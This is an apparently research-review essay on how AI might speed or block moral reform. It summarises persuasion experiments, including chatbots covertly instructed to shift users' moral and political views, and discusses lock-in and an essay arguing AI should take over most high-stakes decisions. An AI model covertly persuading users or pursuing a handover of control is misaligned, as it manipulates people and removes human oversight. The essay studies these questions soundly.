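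Cox, Grace and Shields (2026), in *Have Young Americans Turned Against Gay Rights?*, agree that young men have become notably less supportive of gay rights, but the cause is disputed. They reject the usual explanations that young men have become more religious or more conservative.

A few years of declining support don't show a lasting reversal. American views on abortion have swung back and forth for decades with little difference between generations, according to *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*. They became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and more conservative again in the early 2000s, and by 2022 they were more favourable to legal abortion than at any other time in the survey series. Views of same-sex relationships also hardened within generations before 1991, then softened for nearly 30 years.

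### Before the polls

Hout mentions a large collection of 455 American opinion trends, the earliest of which begins in 1937, more than a century after the British emancipation act. So no survey can show whether antislavery opinion grew because people changed their minds or because their children disagreed with them. The Quakers took 88 years to end slaveholding among their own members, long enough for either process. The British campaign went from its first committee to a Commons vote for gradual abolition in five years, much too fast for generational replacement. But if Brown is right that disapproval was already common, many petitioners may have been acting on an opinion they had held for years.

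Legal change also depends on more than public opinion. Swedish approval of hitting children was falling long before the 1979 ban, while the American ruling on interracial marriage came when most of the public still opposed such marriages. In Britain in the 1820s, Parliament was a bigger obstacle to emancipation than public opinion.

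## Experiments with AI persuasion and AI-assisted deliberation

Kiley and Vaisey found that few American adults lastingly changed their minds on any one question within about four years. In recent experiments, chatbots have shifted people's average support for a policy by more than 10 points on a 100-point scale in 15 minutes. Most of that shift disappears within a year, and the same chatbots can increase or reduce support for a reform.

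### Five minutes on a moral question

Most AI persuasion experiments concern policies, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested judgements of right and wrong. Fifty-three young adults in Hong Kong rated eight acts, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

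For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating without disclosing this. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. For the other four, it discussed a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the acts again.

| Chatbot's aim | People | Average before | Right after | Two weeks later |
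|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| None | 47 | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The immediate shifts are probably real, because ratings hardly moved after the neutral chats. The evidence that they lasted is weaker, because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme answers tend to drift the same way when researchers repeat a question. Over the two weeks, ratings that started above 5 also fell for acts that got only a neutral chat, while ratings the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing, but this comparison suggests that the chatbot's own contribution to leniency shrank.

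Participants also rated how much punishment each act deserved. Those ratings changed less, and after two weeks they did not differ overall between the persuasive and neutral chats. The experiment is therefore relevant to the very beginning of the stage from criticism to campaign, when people come to see something as wrong. If Brown is right about the slave trade, many people saw it as wrong long before anyone organized against it.

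### Against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. In three of its four experiments, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

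The human persuaders were skilled and had good reason to try hard. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

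| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This coaching cut the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1, where each figure compares the AI with debaters in the same experiment. Making the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater removed the lead entirely. Normally it answered almost at once with about 294 words, while debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54.

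The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it made more factual claims, about 37 per conversation compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were largely unable to tell which were false. In moral reform, a tool that persuades by volume gives no obvious advantage to the better cause. The West Indian planters could have used it as easily as the abolitionists, and could have paid for more of it. Hackenburg and colleagues add that cheap AI might help small charities compete with richer opponents.

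A follow-up survey in September 2026 covered 2,782 of the participants, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If the AI's effect faded at a constant rate over ten months, it halved every three or four months. The British campaign against slavery had to keep its supporters for 46 years before Parliament passed the emancipation act, so a single conversation with each supporter would not have been enough. It is not yet known whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

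In other studies, the effects lasted for different lengths of time. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a short chatbot conversation about transgender rights or to no conversation. The chatbot tailored its arguments to each person's moral values. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the question, but much of the increase had disappeared a week later. In an earlier field experiment that they cite, doorstep conversations with human canvassers on the same subject had effects that lasted at least three months. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports that a chatbot's effect on views about American support for Ukraine was still present after a month. The studies differ in too many ways to tell whether the subject explains the difference in duration.

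All these experiments bear on the stage from campaign to law, and only to the extent that legislators follow public opinion.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

The experiments described so far all paid participants to engage with an argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied persuasion by a chatbot that people used mostly for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a specially built assistant. For 1,422 of these voters, they instructed the assistant after four weeks to argue against the voter's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The assistant could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.

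The others kept the ordinary assistant for those eight weeks, and 632 of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income. The researchers asked everyone whether they supported payments of $1,500 a month. The covert argument moved support by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a fuller three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations.

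One reason for the difference is that the assistant rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. But adjusting for this only doubles the covert effect, to about a fifth of the open one. The covert messages were also shorter, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

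Timing probably explains some of the rest. The researchers measured the effect of the open chat immediately, whereas many of the covert mentions came weeks before the final survey. The covert effect was about three times as large among people whose chats had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, though Velez and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal. They had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted.

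Moral subjects would give a covert persuader even fewer chances. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, or one in 2,500. At ten conversations a week, the number the researchers paid for, an average user would raise it about once every five years. An assistant that brought it up more often would risk losing users, since even this restrained version made people slightly more likely to feel that it was trying to persuade them and less willing to keep using it.

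Open persuasion only works on people who are willing to have the conversation, which limits reformers as much as manipulators. The open chat moved supporters of basic income away from it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. A reform movement that relied on such chats could therefore lose supporters to the other side's chatbot faster than it gained new ones.

### Getting people to act

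Brown asked why some people acted on their disapproval of the slave trade when many others shared it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) addresses that question more directly than the studies of opinion do. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, an AI tried to persuade people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. The subjects included nuclear weapons, voting reform and the suffering of mother pigs on farms. Compared with a neutral chat, the persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

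The chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. Of eight strategies, giving facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for collecting signatures. The researchers compared only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could have missed a moderate relationship between the two effects. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. This suggests that AI could shorten the stage from criticism to campaign by getting sympathisers to act, without changing many minds.

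Signing a petition, however, takes far less commitment than Thomas Clarkson's years of campaigning against the slave trade. The June study's fourth experiment gives a reason to doubt that a chat produces commitment like Clarkson's. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

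### The Habermas Machine

Other tools are meant to help a divided group agree. The best known is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers built and tested in a 2024 study. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, perhaps 32. A second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the group the winning drafts. The members rank these and criticise the top-ranked one, and the system uses their criticisms to write new drafts. At the end, the members choose between the first winning statement and the revised one. The process takes about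 15 minutes.

The voting rule favours drafts that win head-to-head comparisons. Suppose draft A supports a reform, draft C opposes it and draft B is a compromise. In a group of five, the model predicts that two people would rank them A, B, C, two would rank them C, B, A, and one would rank them B, A, C. B beats both A and C by three votes to two, so it wins even though only one person ranks it first.

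The 2024 study had 5,734 participants in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). People preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the share at just over 56%. Groups were less divided after the process. The first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave the minority extra weight.

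That extra weight could help reformers, who usually start as a minority. But a statement most people can accept may also postpone reform. In 1716 the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting settled for a mild caution against buying newly imported slaves, 60 years before it made slaveholding grounds for expulsion. An AI looking for common ground among those Quakers would probably have written something similar, and the people they enslaved would not have been in the group. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites a related objection by Volpe, who argues that the philosopher Jürgen Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus.

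The Habermas Machine is relevant to the stage from campaign to law, but it speeds up drafting, which was probably never a very slow part of that stage. It drafts a statement in seconds, while human mediators need several minutes. Tessler and colleagues give the example of the American rules for allocating donated kidneys, which took 20 years of public consultation to revise. Drafting can hardly have accounted for much of that time.

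Later work has found other obstacles. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a separate study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation when AI helped to run it, especially if they already distrusted AI. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants still have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. That would let far more people take part, but they would have fewer chances to reconsider their own views, and such reconsideration is much of what deliberation could contribute to moral reform.

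### Arguing with an invented opponent

On some subjects there may be no common ground. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CONSIDER, a prototype built for disputes such as abortion and war, which people often avoid because their position is part of who they are. The tool tries to help users understand what they value and exactly where the other side disagrees, without trying to change their position. This aim comes from John Stuart Mill's view that a belief nobody challenges becomes "dead dogma".

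The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete. An AI agent asks what they believe, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for them to correct. A second agent uses the summary to invent a realistic opponent with fixed values and commitments, and a third argues from that opponent's position. Fixing the opponent's views should keep the AI from gradually agreeing with the user, as chatbots tend to. Other models then analyse the conversation and show the user where the two sides agreed, where they differed, and how much uncertainty the user admitted.

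No trial has yet tested whether CONSIDER works. Sixteen experts tried it at a seminar in February 2026 and identified several risks. Users might treat the exchange as a contest and become more entrenched in their views, prefer using it to arguing with people, or gradually adopt its wording to describe their own values.

Some evidence counts against the first of these worries. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had chatbots argue with 1,035 people against their most polarised political views, and those views became less extreme. Chatbots that listened attentively also left people more willing to talk to opponents.

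Hohnen-Ford and colleagues doubt that less extreme views are a good measure of success. Someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine. The same doubt applies to most of the persuasion experiments, at least until a later survey finds that the change has lasted. Another reason for caution is that ending slavery at once was an extreme position in the 1780s, and a tool that moved everyone towards the middle would have deprived the abolitionists of some of their most committed supporters. CONSIDER could still help turn criticism into a campaign if it got people to discuss a practice they would otherwise avoid mentioning.

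### Meat, the death penalty and the cane

Few experiments deal with entrenched practices themselves. Karakaş and Jaeger (2025), in *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption*, asked 101 people about eating meat before and after a short conversation with ChatGPT. Afterwards the participants were less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is natural and necessary, but no less convinced that it is normal and nice. Because the same people answered both times, some of the change could come from their guessing what the researchers hoped to find. The study did not measure what the participants ate.

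*Simulating Persuasive Dialogues on Meat Reduction with Generative Agents* (2025) used language models to play the people being persuaded. The simulated sceptic at first became less willing to cut down on meat, then more willing after about three rounds. This is evidence about how language models behave, so at most it might suggest how long a conversation with a real person should be.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with an assistant whose suggested text favoured one side. The topics included the death penalty, standardised tests and votes for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Writers' stated views moved towards the assistant's, and Scientific American reports that this happened even among people who did not use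 its suggestions. Teng and colleagues found that warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift. Such assistants could presumably build support for executions as well as opposition to them. Either shift is relevant to the stage between campaign and law, though a government that has kept the penalty against majority opinion might ignore it.

These experiments barely address corporal punishment. One of the eight acts in Teng's experiment was a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, but the reported averages combine it with the other acts.

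None of these experiments tests the stage from law to practice, where Sweden used pamphlets and milk cartons to tell parents about its ban on hitting children. A trial would be fairly easy to design. In a country with a ban, researchers could offer a random half of parents a chatbot that suggests other ways to handle misbehaviour, then ask the children a year later whether their parents still hit them.

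## Theoretical arguments: would AI shorten the lag or fix values before reform comes?

AI could shorten the lag between criticism and reform by speeding up argument, research and law-making. It could also let people in power lock in their values for so long that a reform never comes. Nobody has seen either happen on the scale theorists expect, so these arguments combine past rates of reform with assumptions about future technology.

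### Surviving first and deciding later

The option value argument is a reason to prevent human extinction even for someone unsure whether the future will be good. Extinction would leave nobody to correct humanity's mistakes, while later people could decide with more knowledge and still turn back from a bad path. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, apply the argument to settling other planets, which could create vast numbers of happy or miserable beings. If later people judged that the misery would outweigh the happiness, they could stay on Earth.

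Brauner and Grosse-Holz nevertheless consider the option's value fairly small. To turn down settlement on moral grounds, later people would need good values, an accurate idea of what settlement would be like, and enough coordination to stop any group from leaving. People with all of these would probably settle space humanely. The worst futures would probably be controlled by cruel or indifferent rulers, or by an AI system with alien goals, and no such rulers or system would use the option. In a rough model where the value of the future had a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.9 in arbitrary units, the option was worth 0.07.

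*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* makes the same objection and collects similar ones from other writers. Lukas Gloor expects most future suffering to come from cases where events "unexpectedly pass a point of no return". Anthony DiGiovanni warns that people might settle distant stars before they finish thinking about what they value, and then be too far apart to coordinate.

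The argument has the same weakness when applied to an existing practice. Someone in 1700 who hoped that later generations would end slavery in the British colonies would have been right, but only because the planters had no way to make their values permanent. If the planters had found a way in 1750, Britain could have survived and kept slavery. Survival leads to reform only if reform comes before lock-in, the point after which powerful actors can come to hold only a much narrower range of values for a very long time.

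### A century of technology in a decade

Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. According to estimates from early 2025, AI models were becoming about ten times more efficient to run each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold a year. If those trends continued until AI did as much research as people, AI's contribution would grow about 25-fold a year and soon far exceed the human one.

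MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold speed-up by imagining the century after 1925 compressed into a decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. After the European empires dissolve, 30 new states form within a year.

If everything sped up equally, history would take the same course in less time. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think human thought, learning and conversation are hard to speed up, and many institutions have rigid schedules. They suggest imagining that inventions arrived at their usual pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Reformers would then have a tenth of the usual time to notice a new wrong, organise against it and change the law.

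MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up research most where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics, and less where they need slow experiments. Moral philosophy doesn't require experiments, so AI might greatly speed up the search for moral arguments while legislatures and courts keep roughly their present pace.

The British campaign against slavery took 150 years: 99 before the London committee of 1787, 46 more until the emancipation act, and 5 of apprenticeship. If AI made only the first stage ten times faster, the total would fall to about 61 years. Even if the first stage took no time, 51 years would remain. The total would fall to about 20 years only if Parliament also moved ten times faster.

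The estimate of 61 years is based on the assumption that the first stage was long because arguments were lacking. The chronology does little to support this. The Germantown Quakers set out a clear argument in 1688, and the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting put off acting on it for decades without refuting it. If Brown is right that the American Revolution turned existing disapproval into a campaign, better pamphlets might have saved only a few years, because they would not have made the Revolution start sooner.

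Reform might also have to arrive within the compressed decade. At the British hazard rate of 1/150 a year, the chance of that is 1 − exp(−10/150), or about 6%. If reform kept pace with technology, at ten times that rate, the chance would be 1 − exp(−100/150), or about 49%. The practice would then still have about an even chance of surviving a century's worth of inventions.

The same calculation works for the death penalty and the corporal punishment of children, using the rates at which countries have abolished or banned them.

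| Case | Hazard rate per year | Chance within ten years | Chance if ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slavery in British colonies, 1688–1838 | 0.67% | 6% | 49% |
| Full abolition of the death penalty, 1863–1977 | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| Full abolition of the death penalty, 2017–2025 | 1.1% | 10% | 67% |
| Full bans on corporal punishment, 2020–2026 | 1.3% | 12% | 73% |

The 49% figure is based on a single ending, and its rough 95% interval runs from 9% to 99%. The other rates are based on 9 to 16 endings each, but they give the chance for one country, and a practice can last much longer in the world as a whole. At ten times the recent rate, about 29 of the 86 countries that had not fully abolished the death penalty by the end of 2025 would still have it ten years later.

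The rate of reform can rise sharply, as when the hazard rate for abolishing the death penalty rose about eightfold after 1977. But the likely causes were campaigns, democratisation and the fall of communist governments, so the increase is poor evidence that faster technology would have the same effect.

### How values could stay fixed

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it feasible to preserve almost any set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They stress that being feasible does not make such preservation likely.

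They first argue that computers can copy information without error and keep the copies in many places. A stored AI system that holds certain values, or a simulation of a human mind, could also judge cases that the writers of a law had not foreseen.

An institution would then need to act on those values. Today it has to rely on people, who have their own aims. Brazil's 1831 ban on importing slaves failed largely because governments tolerated the smuggling. AI officials could in principle pursue exactly the law's aims. Their aims might drift as they learned, but the institution could restart an untouched copy of the original system for each hard case, or let many copies vote.

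Finally, the institution would need enough economic and military power to stop anyone from overthrowing it. Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and protection solid. They are less sure about acting on the values, because developers did not yet know how to reliably give an AI system a chosen set of goals. If developers never solve that problem but keep building more capable systems, humans, including reformers, could lose control permanently.

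MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) discusses how advanced technology could remove the forces that have disrupted established values. Several of these forces contributed to the reforms of the last two centuries.

| Source of change | What could end it | A reform it helped bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die | Very long lives, or AI copies of a ruler | End of the Gulag system, dated to the year after Stalin's death |
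| New generations hold different values | Parents or states that design their successors' values | Growing acceptance of same-sex relationships |
| Foreign governments apply pressure | A single world power, or territory too easy to defend | Brazil's second ban on slave imports |
| Subjects rebel | AI soldiers and police that never change sides | Haiti's independence |

The evidence on rulers' deaths is mixed. Finnveden and colleagues cite Anders Sandberg's analysis, which found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. They also cite Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in communist China and the Soviet Union. Both could be right, since a few rulers may hold on until they die even if the average gain is small. China's end date for large-scale forced labour, 1979, is three years after Mao's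 death. But two famous cases can't show how often a ruler's death leads to reform.

The effect of generational turnover is easier to estimate. In the American survey data, turnover accounted for a little over a third of the rise in acceptance of same-sex relationships, so without it the rise would have been slower but still large. MacAskill worries about longer lives, but also about people being able to design their successors, whether AI systems or children, and choose what those successors want. A planter in 1780 could leave his estate to his son but couldn't make sure that the son would want to keep slaves. People might also alter their own minds so that no argument could change them, perhaps under pressure to prove their loyalty to a religion or party.

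Lock-in could begin with only temporary control. In MacAskill's example, a world government expects to hold power for 10 years, uses them to secure another 20, and uses those to secure 40 more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third, which means the futures still possible in 2100 will probably differ less in value than those possible now. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than extinction or AI takeover. The estimate is a personal judgement, and there is no record of past lock-ins to check it against.

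Individual countries could also lock in their own values, even if no single set prevailed worldwide. If every country's law on the death penalty had become permanent at the end of 2025, 86 countries would have kept it in law and the 113 that had abolished it would have been unable to bring it back. Finnveden and colleagues accept that some stability would be good, for instance to protect basic human rights, and suggest institutions that resist every change except those that come from moral reflection or a democratic vote.

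### Models that learn from the people they influence

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes how beliefs could become entrenched without anyone planning it. Chatbots learn from what people write, people learn from chatbots, and the next version of the chatbot learns from those people. This becomes dangerous when people trust the chatbot too much and mistake their own views, repeated back to them, for new evidence.

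Suppose everyone is 60% sure that a practice is acceptable, or odds of 1.5 to 1. A model trained on their writing gives the same odds. If they treat its answer as independent evidence of the same strength, they multiply 1.5 by 1.5 and become 69% sure. After two more rounds, each with a model trained on their updated views, they are 96% sure, although nobody has learned anything new.

The paper found a similar loss of diversity in simulations. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, it found that the range of concepts narrowed around the release of new model versions. It describes this as partial support for the hypothesis. However, a narrower range of concepts is very different from a fixed moral view, and a new version may also change who uses a chatbot and for what, which could explain some of the narrowing.

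Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, so the models can pick up the raters' moral blind spots. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) propose a possible remedy called "progress alignment", in which models learn from the history of moral change as well as from present opinion. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two models for each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of the time. They then set other AI systems three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting later ones, and interacting with the stand-ins without holding back their movement towards the views people later came to hold.

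The first results don't settle whether prediction helps. With one training method, the best system that projected past trends forward scored 29.5 at predicting later values, against 23.3 for the best system that only followed current preferences. With another method, the two scored almost the same, at 31.3 and 31.7. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory. Nearly all the texts are in English, and the stand-in models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

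More fundamentally, the prediction test rewards a system for being close to whatever values came next, whether or not they were better. A system that projected French colonial policy forward from 1794, when France abolished slavery, would have missed its return in 1802. A system that predicted the return would have scored well, even though it was predicting a moral disaster. Forecasts based on trends can also fail quickly, as Charlesworth and colleagues' forecast for American biases did after 2020.

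### Better evidence, cheaper enforcement and handing over decisions

AI could help reformers even if it never settled a moral question. For example, it could repeat Schwarz and Allain's worldwide review of slavery laws every year. Labour inspectors could use it to search payrolls and shipping records for signs of forced labour. Brauner and Grosse-Holz write that future people may understand other beings' experiences much better, which could matter for practices whose victims can't speak for themselves.

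Cheaper enforcement would help most where a government wants to enforce a law but can't afford to. Lack of money was seldom the main obstacle to ending slavery. Mauritania's officials rarely used the laws they had, and officials in Alabama earned money from forced labour. Sweden deliberately attached no penalty to its ban on smacking children. A government could enforce such a ban more strictly by putting cameras in every home, but many people would consider that a worse wrong than an occasional smack, and the government could use the same cameras to find its critics.

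The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes much further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, written for Forethought in June 2026. The essay proposes that AI systems eventually make most high-stakes decisions, as long as they keep examining their moral views and revise them when they find good reasons. It argues that developers could give such systems far more virtue than evolution gave people. The systems would also be more intelligent than people and could keep up with very fast technological change.

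Bentham's Bulldog doubts that AI advice would be enough to bring about moral reform while people stay in charge. People who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it. Reformers also tend to win the changes that people resist least, so the errors that remain are the ones people most want to keep. If AI advisers recommended drastic action to help wild animals, most people would probably ignore them. If this reasoning is right, people would hear better arguments sooner but act on them no faster, which counts against the hope that such arguments will shorten the lag.

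The proposal sets demanding conditions for a handover. There should be strong evidence that the systems are not secretly pursuing other goals. They should be excellent at philosophy, have stable preferences, be far more intelligent than people and have a record of good decisions in less important work, such as running a company. They should also remain willing to change their values. To prevent a power grab, governments could require systems from several companies to agree on a plan. If the handover came early, people should have a legal way to take control back.

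Much of the case for accepting a loss of human control depends on how badly people would otherwise do. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a compromise among reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of an ideal one, and that an unguided future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. The loss of control could be worth it if the gaps are that large, but it is much harder to justify if they are small.

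The obvious objection to a handover is that it would disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog replies that conscious digital minds might one day vastly outnumber people, so denying them political rights would disenfranchise far more beings. People could also keep control of the solar system and leave decisions about distant space to AI. The argument from numbers depends on whether digital minds would have experiences that matter, which nobody knows. Dividing control would better protect people's own affairs, but only if the AI kept to the agreement.

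Testing an AI's moral judgement would also be difficult. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems have become better than the best human philosophers. But examiners share many of the blind spots of their time. If the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting had set such a test in 1716, it would probably have failed an AI that demanded immediate emancipation and passed one that advised "caution and not censure". The essay compares a human veto over a superior AI to a beginner's veto over the world's best chess player. Everyone can see who won a chess game, but Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that ethics has no comparable check and promises to discuss the problem in a later essay.

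Critics also worry that a handover to AI would be irreversible. Bentham's Bulldog answers that human rule can lock in harmful institutions too, and that it isn't obvious why giving AI power it might later return is riskier than leaving power with people, who might later lose it to AI. One reason it could be riskier is that people who had given AI control of the courts and the army could take it back only if the AI let them. Waiting usually keeps both choices open, unless human leaders are about to lock in their own values.

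### Does reasoning drive moral progress?

The idea that faster moral argument would speed up reform assumes that argument has caused reform before. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* (2024) concludes that nobody knows whether it has. The paper examines reasoning as a direct cause, where many people reason their way to better views. It sets aside the possibility that a few people do the reasoning and their views then spread through prestige, law or social pressure.

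People who argue that reasoning directly causes moral change have pointed to experiments with trolley dilemmas, in which saving five people means that one person dies. Changing the order in which people read two versions moved the average judgement of one version by about half a point on a seven-point scale. That is tiny compared with a change from accepting slavery to condemning it. A review of experiments that encouraged or hindered reflection found that most had no significant effect on moral judgements. Small changes could still add up if people reasoned often and the changes lasted, but the paper found no studies that could establish either.

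The historical argument also has gaps. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 40 learn the facts about slave ships and 40 turn against slavery. This doesn't show that the facts persuaded anyone, because the two groups may be different people. Even if they are the same people, they might have sought out the facts after changing their minds, or growing prosperity might have made them both more curious and more generous. Historians rarely have records good enough to rule these possibilities out.

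*Let's not get ahead of ourselves* gives no evidence that reasoning has been useless. Benezet and Clarkson clearly reasoned about slavery, though others may have followed them for different reasons. Recent chatbot experiments are better evidence that factual claims can change opinions, although much of the effect fades and false claims can be as persuasive as true ones. In the British case, reasoning most plausibly supplied the arguments early, and something else determined when people acted on them. If so, AI would speed up the supply of arguments, which was not what held reform back.

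### Why lock-in might never happen

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson disputes the other half of the argument. He points out that something can live forever and still change its values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can last indefinitely, but programmers keep altering it, and it works less well as its surroundings change. A world of immortal beings could also stay competitive, with none of them able to impose its values on the rest. Hanson thinks lasting control would require a single AI system to outgrow everyone else very suddenly, which he considers unlikely.

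The history of the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting supports part of this view. It advised mild caution about slavery in 1716 and began expelling slaveholders in 1776, but most of the people who attended in 1716 were dead by then. An institution can change its values because its members die and are replaced, so its history is weak evidence about what would happen if they didn't die.

Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values. MacAskill hopes for a long period of collective reflection before humanity makes irreversible choices, but Hanson warns that a central authority strong enough to organise that reflection and restrain competition might itself cause lock-in. This objection is persuasive because the authority would need to resist the same temptation as any other ruler. MacAskill accepts in *What We Owe the Future* that preventing lock-in would mean locking in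 some institutions.

In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, treats lock-in as one of the less developed parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks technology could remove ageing, natural disasters and disorder as sources of change, but is less sure that it would end competition between societies. Competition might fade if one country gained a decisive lead, if the major powers divided up space by treaty, or if settlements proved easy to defend.

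Continued competition would not necessarily favour reform. Karnofsky suggests that it might leave the galaxy to the most aggressive and hard-working beings, whatever their morals. Past competition has both helped and hindered reform. British warships helped end Brazil's slave trade, but fear of Russia led five countries to give up the ban on landmines.

Karnofsky's strongest reason to take lock-in seriously is that it could be irreversible. A society that avoids lock-in this year could still choose it next year, and might then never be able to undo that choice. Even a small yearly risk would therefore add up over a long enough period. The argument fails if locked-in societies can still change, as most past regimes that hoped to last forever did.

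### When reform and lock-in speed up unequally

If reform has a constant chance h of arriving each year and lock-in has a constant chance k, the chance that reform comes first is h/(h + k). Suppose h is 1/150, as in the British case, and lock-in has a 10% chance per century, which makes k about 0.1% a year. Reform then comes first 86% of the time. If AI makes both ten times faster, the outcome arrives sooner, but reform still comes first 86% of the time.

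Reform is less likely to come before lock-in if lock-in speeds up more than reform does. If lock-in becomes ten times as likely each year while the expected wait for reform falls only from 150 years to 61, reform comes first 61% of the time. Speeding up moral argument can therefore shorten the expected lag and still leave a reform less likely to happen at all.

The historical record gives rough values for h, though they vary widely between practices and the British value comes from a single case. The record also supports the idea that the stages would speed up unequally, because a third of the British lag came after the campaign had begun, when the pace depended on Parliament, the planters and the law. But k is an invented number. No society has fixed its values for millions of years, and past regimes' failure to do so is weak evidence about rulers with much better technology. The tenfold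 speed-up of moral argument is also an assumption, and so is the idea that earlier reformers were held back by a lack of argument.

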